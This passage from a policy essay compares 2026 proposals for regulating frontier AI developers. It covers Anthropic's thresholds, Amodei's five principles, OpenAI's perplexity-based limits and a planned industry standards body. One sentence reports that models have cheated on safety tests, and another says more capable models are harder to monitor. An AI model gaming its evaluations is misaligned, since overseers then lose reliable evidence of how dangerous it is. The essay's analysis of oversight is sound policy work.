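A law also has to define which developers it covers, and a fixed threshold can become outdated. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a partisan blog, notes that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ training operations, whereas California and New York use 10²⁶ and current frontier models take about 10²⁷. The post's concern is for small companies, but under the June framework a developer would be covered only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent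 more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggested reviewing these criteria at least annually and eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capabilities.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed rules considerably stricter than his company's draft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists his five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using it internally, or prepared to release it. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access to the company as an employee, an arrangement Amodei modelled on bank supervision.

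Two of the principles would let the government stop a model. Under the second, it could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive ones. The government would judge each case individually, but through a fixed procedure. The fifth principle is closer to a fixed criterion. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

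In Hot Air's summary of Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency would set both the capability thresholds and the required safeguards. Amodei suggests the federal government's AI testing centre. Developers could then no longer loosen their own criteria, which neither the EU code nor SB 53 prevents, but the agency could loosen them under pressure from developers or the White House. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of care even if they followed the rules. Both measures would help if the agency set its standards too low.

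The speed limit is the easiest part to write as a fixed rule. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. An inspector would mostly check dates and records of use. This fits the record so far, in which rules about developers' own conduct have worked better than forecasts about future models. The boundaries would still cause arguments. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks.

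Bullock liked the essay but didn't believe it described what Anthropic would lobby for. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his view that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that the draft attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. As a test, he proposed that somebody write the strong bill and Anthropic state publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has said that passing as much of his programme as possible will be one of his top priorities, so the test should produce an answer fairly soon.

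Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, raise a deeper objection. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, and that companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a model's capabilities, but a cap also restricts harmless work. Amodei prefers thresholds, which are probably the better choice if regulators can build adequate tests. Westover and Sheffield have good reason to doubt that they can, since models have saturated existing tests and cheated on them.

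A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Developers would lose most of their discretion, although someone would still need a test for deciding which systems the ban covers.

Few people have the expertise to judge whether a developer has met its criteria, and some of them have gone to work for developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on verifying developers' claims, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. Hot Air goes further and alleges that supposedly independent evaluators are in effect part of Anthropic's circle, though its personal insinuations deserve little weight. Bank supervisors have a similar problem, and an obvious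 rule to borrow would be a waiting period before evaluators may join the companies they assessed.

### OpenAI's shared yardstick

Altman and Brockman's proposal for common limits came out on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls them "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to Pachocki's essay of 22 November. OpenAI argues for common standards on the grounds that it paused work on its most capable models in September, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

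To set the limits, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. If a passage has N pieces and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gave the four pieces of the passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is 128^(1/4) ≈ 3.4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 3.4 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

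OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, partly because they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two equally good models each give the same 100-word passage a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. A laboratory that divides the passage into 100 pieces reports a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16, while one that divides it into 130 reports 2^(400/130) ≈ 8.4. Averaging over characters instead of pieces would remove this difference. The laboratories would also have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of their training data, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it very well.

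A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer that had reached the limit could keep making its model more useful, and more dangerous, without lowering its perplexity. The "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and OpenAI hasn't specified them.

The proposal suggests what to measure and little else. It has no pass mark. A developer that reaches a threshold must show "sufficient" safeguards, which is close to the wording that leaves so much room for interpretation in OpenAI's own framework. The first threshold concerns monitoring because OpenAI finds that more capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "require some degree of judgment", and InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't settle what role governments would have. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports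 that Altman described the proposal, fairly, as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### Three rivals and a rulebook

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body by early 2027 with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. It could fill in such details. If its members could change a standard only by agreement, a company that wanted to relax one for its own next model would have to persuade two rivals, who would have little reason to help it release sooner. That would be a better check than most companies have now, but it would fail in the case that matters most, when all three find the same safeguard too expensive and gain from dropping it.

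Competition law may also limit what the three can agree. Because of legal concerns, Mowshowitz avoided asking Anthropic to commit publicly to holding back models. He argues that companies face no antitrust problem when they agree to something in response to a law or a lawsuit. A standards body with a government mandate would be legally safer for its members than a private one, and the government could then insist on approving amendments.

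| Instrument | Sets the criteria | Judges the model | Can amend the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Each developer | The developer, with the AI Office assessing compliance | Each developer, giving reasons |
| SB 53 | Each developer | The developer, with government checks on its claims | Each developer |
| White House framework | The administration | The administration | The administration |
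| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department brings a case | Congress |
| Amodei's fifth principle | A government agency | The agency | The agency |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers jointly, with society deciding how far AI may surpass people | Left open | Left open |
| Planned standards body | Probably its members | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the rules already in place, shown in the first two rows, the developer can still change its own criteria. The EU or California could limit this by providing that an amended criterion doesn't apply to any model the developer has already begun to test, unless the amendment makes the criterion stricter. An official could enforce most of this by comparing the date testing began with the date of the amendment, and would need technical help only when the developer claimed that a changed criterion was stricter. A developer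 could still set a low standard, but it would have to do so before it knew how the model had scored.
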